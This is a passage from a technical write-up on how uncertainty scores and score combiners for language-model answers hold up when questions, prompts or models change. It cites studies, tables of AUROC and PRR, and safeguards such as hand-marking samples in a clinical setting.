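Both columns again show the best result on the test data, which an operator choosing in advance could not count on.

The combiners in this test used scores that need no training, such as agreement between samples and the model's assessment of its own answer. A shift in the questions can make these scores less useful, but they don't rely on a fitted estimator that could fail, and higher confidence usually still means the answer is more likely to be correct. It is then mainly the combiner's weights that can be out of date, which may lower the AUROC only slightly. In the two-score example, if both separations were 1.2 on the new questions, the old weights would give an AUROC of 0.880 and the best weights 0.885.

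The two studies also differ in how much the questions changed. For Llama's combiner, they changed from summaries and written answers to multiple choice, whereas for the other combiners they changed from one set of mathematics problems to another. Chauhan and colleagues also used hosted models from Google and OpenAI, while the Llama model was open and had 8 billion parameters. Any of these differences could explain why one test found large losses and the other did not. To separate their effects, a study would need to test both kinds of input on the same model, with both a small and a large change in the questions. Chauhan and colleagues warn that moving from mathematics to factual questions might cause much larger losses than they measured.

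### Ambiguity and several correct answers

Questions can also change in form while the subject stays the same. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another asks for one of several correct answers, such as an animal that lives in the desert. The third leaves out essential information, as in "When was that building constructed?", and only a request for clarification counts as correct. Five models answered the questions, and the table shows the average PRR over the first 75% of the rejection curve.

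| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| CoCoA, the product of the two | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

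When a question has several correct answers, the model divides its probability among them and its samples disagree, so good responses look doubtful. Ambiguity makes bad responses look safe, because the model often settles on one reading of the question and answers it confidently and consistently when it should have asked for clarification. None of the models asked for clarification on more than 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and three never did.

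Combining scores doesn't solve this problem when the scores share a fault. CoCoA multiplies disagreement by an uncertainty score computed from the answer's probability. Both factors are too high on questions with several correct answers and too low on ambiguous ones. CoCoA had a slightly higher PRR than either factor on questions with a single correct answer, but a slightly lower PRR than sequence probability when all three kinds of question were mixed. The study did not include trained estimators or fitted combiners, which could in principle learn to treat each kind of question differently.

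The averages hide large differences between models. When questions had several correct answers instead of one, the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for Llama-3.3-70B but barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.594 to 0.585. Some of this variation may be chance, especially for GPT-4.1, the most accurate model. It made only 28 mistakes on the 539 questions with one correct answer, so its PRR depends on where those mistakes fall in the ranking.

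A possible remedy is to estimate whether a question is ambiguous and adjust the score accordingly. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, train one error predictor, $E_u$, for unambiguous questions and another, $E_a$, for ambiguous ones. If $a$ is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous, the combined prediction is

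$$(1-a)\,E_u + a\,E_a.$$

A question with $a = 0.5$ gets the average of the two predictions, so no question has to be assigned entirely to one group. Reported gains exceed 10 points of PRR (0.10 on the scale used here) for some individual scores. The approach helped even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, though not by design.

Ambiguity is hard to detect, however. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most informative single feature was a hidden state from a middle layer, with an AUROC of 0.73 for identifying ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a dataset built to contain them. On TriviaQA, no feature exceeded 0.57. The ambiguity detector is also trained, so it may become less accurate when the questions change.

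### Thresholds set on other questions

A score can rank answers just as well after the questions change and still need a new threshold. In the experiments by Chauhan and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash was wrong on 7% of HotpotQA questions and 69% of SimpleQA questions. Suppose a logistic combiner gives calibrated probabilities on HotpotQA, and its inputs have the same distribution on both datasets for right answers and for wrong answers. The odds of error at any score are then about 30 times as high on SimpleQA, so an answer with a stated 10% chance of being wrong would actually have a 77% chance. Correcting the probabilities would not change the order of the answers, so AUROC would not reveal the problem.

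*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* measures how well thresholds carry over. The researchers set each threshold on 500 marked answers to catch a target share of the wrong ones, then checked what share of the wrong answers it caught among 1,000 TriviaQA answers. They repeated this for targets from 0 to 100% and averaged the absolute differences between the target and actual shares. The table gives these averages in percentage points for thresholds set on TriviaQA itself, on Natural Questions (another set of factual questions) and on GSM8K (mathematics).

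| Model and score | Set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, average log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, SAPLMA (trained) | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, LARS (trained) | 3.5 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, average log-probability | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
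| GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LARS (trained) | 4.8 | 12.5 | 28.9 |

LARS is a small trained model that takes as input the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities. Its thresholds for GPT-4o-mini were accurate on TriviaQA but were off by almost 29 points when they were set on mathematics problems. P(True), which needs no such training, was off by 25.5 points for Llama. Only four of the 19 scores in the study, including semantic entropy, stayed within 10 points in every test.

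Withholding the intended share of wrong answers still doesn't guarantee the intended error rate among the answers given. Suppose a threshold withholds 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given, is 2.7% if 10% of all answers are wrong, but 14.3% if 40% are. A certificate that this rate is at most 5% on the old questions therefore can't be relied on for the new ones.

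The same study also changed the prompts while keeping the questions the same. Spelling mistakes and earlier conversation had little effect on how well most scores ranked answers. Telling the model to be confident worsened the rankings more, particularly for the probability-based scores of GPT-4o-mini, while scores based on agreement between samples were less affected. An operator who rewrites the system's instructions should therefore check the scores again, even if patients ask the same questions.

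### Moving a combiner to another language model

When an estimator uses hidden states, the operator has to train a new one on the answers of each new model. Hidden states differ in size between models, and even when the sizes match, the same position may not represent the same thing.

A combiner of agreement, self-assessment and token probabilities will run on any model that provides those scores, but its old weights may be unsuitable. Chauhan and colleagues did not test such a move, and they warn that it might cause larger losses than moving between similar datasets. Their results for individual models on SimpleQA show how it could go wrong:

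| Best single score of each type | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| From one answer's token probabilities | 0.842 | 0.542 |
| From text alone | 0.840 | 0.845 |

A combiner fitted to GPT-4o could reasonably give both types of score about the same weight. On Gemini-2.5-Pro, the token probabilities would then add little but noise. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.3, equal weights would give an AUROC of about 0.76 on Gemini-2.5-Pro, compared with 0.845 for the text score alone. Text-only combiners might transfer better, but the table covers only one dataset, and the best text score may differ between the two models.

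A new version of a hosted model can cause the same problem, even if the operator didn't choose to update. The cautious choice is to treat each version as a new model and check the scores again.

### Safeguards for a new source of questions

The most useful safeguard is to mark a small random sample of answers to the new questions. The operator can compare the combination with each of its parts on this sample and go back to a single score if the combination does clearly worse. In the two-score example, the combination's AUROC is 0.065 below that of sequence probability. With 150 marked answers, 45 of them wrong, this difference has a standard error of about 0.045, so a sample of this size would often fail to show the loss clearly. At three minutes an answer, the marking takes seven and a half hours. Four times as many answers would halve the standard error and usually reveal the loss, but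 would take 30 hours to mark.

The single score also needs checking, because sequence probability did worse than random on some summaries and long medical answers. If no answers have been marked yet, the choice of method can depend on how much the questions have changed. A combiner of untrained scores is a reasonable default for similar questions. If the format or task has changed and the combiner includes a trained estimator, the evidence favours HUQ or a single untrained score over a fitted regression.

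An operator with 100 or more marked answers can refit the combiner. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, a linear model converted 19 scores to estimated probabilities and combined them using 100 marked answers. It matched or beat the best single score in all four combinations of model and dataset, with PRR gains of up to 0.04. A plain average of the standardised scores was less dependable, gaining 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA but losing 0.10 for Llama on GSM8K.

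An operator who expects the questions to change can also give the trained estimator less weight from the start. Halving its weight in the two-score example lowers the AUROC on the old questions from 0.899 to 0.885 but raises it on the new ones from 0.695 to 0.742.

The questions have probably changed if the share of answers that pass a fixed threshold falls from, say, 75% to 55%, or if many distances exceed every value in the reference set. Both signs can be checked without marking answers as right or wrong. Their absence is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the scores can keep the same overall distribution while becoming worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

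The marked sample has to include answers the system would release as well as those it would withhold. In normal operation, clinicians review only the withheld answers, so they don't catch confident mistakes that have already reached patients. The operator could also send them a random share of the released answers, then use the added marks to reset the threshold and estimate the current error rate.
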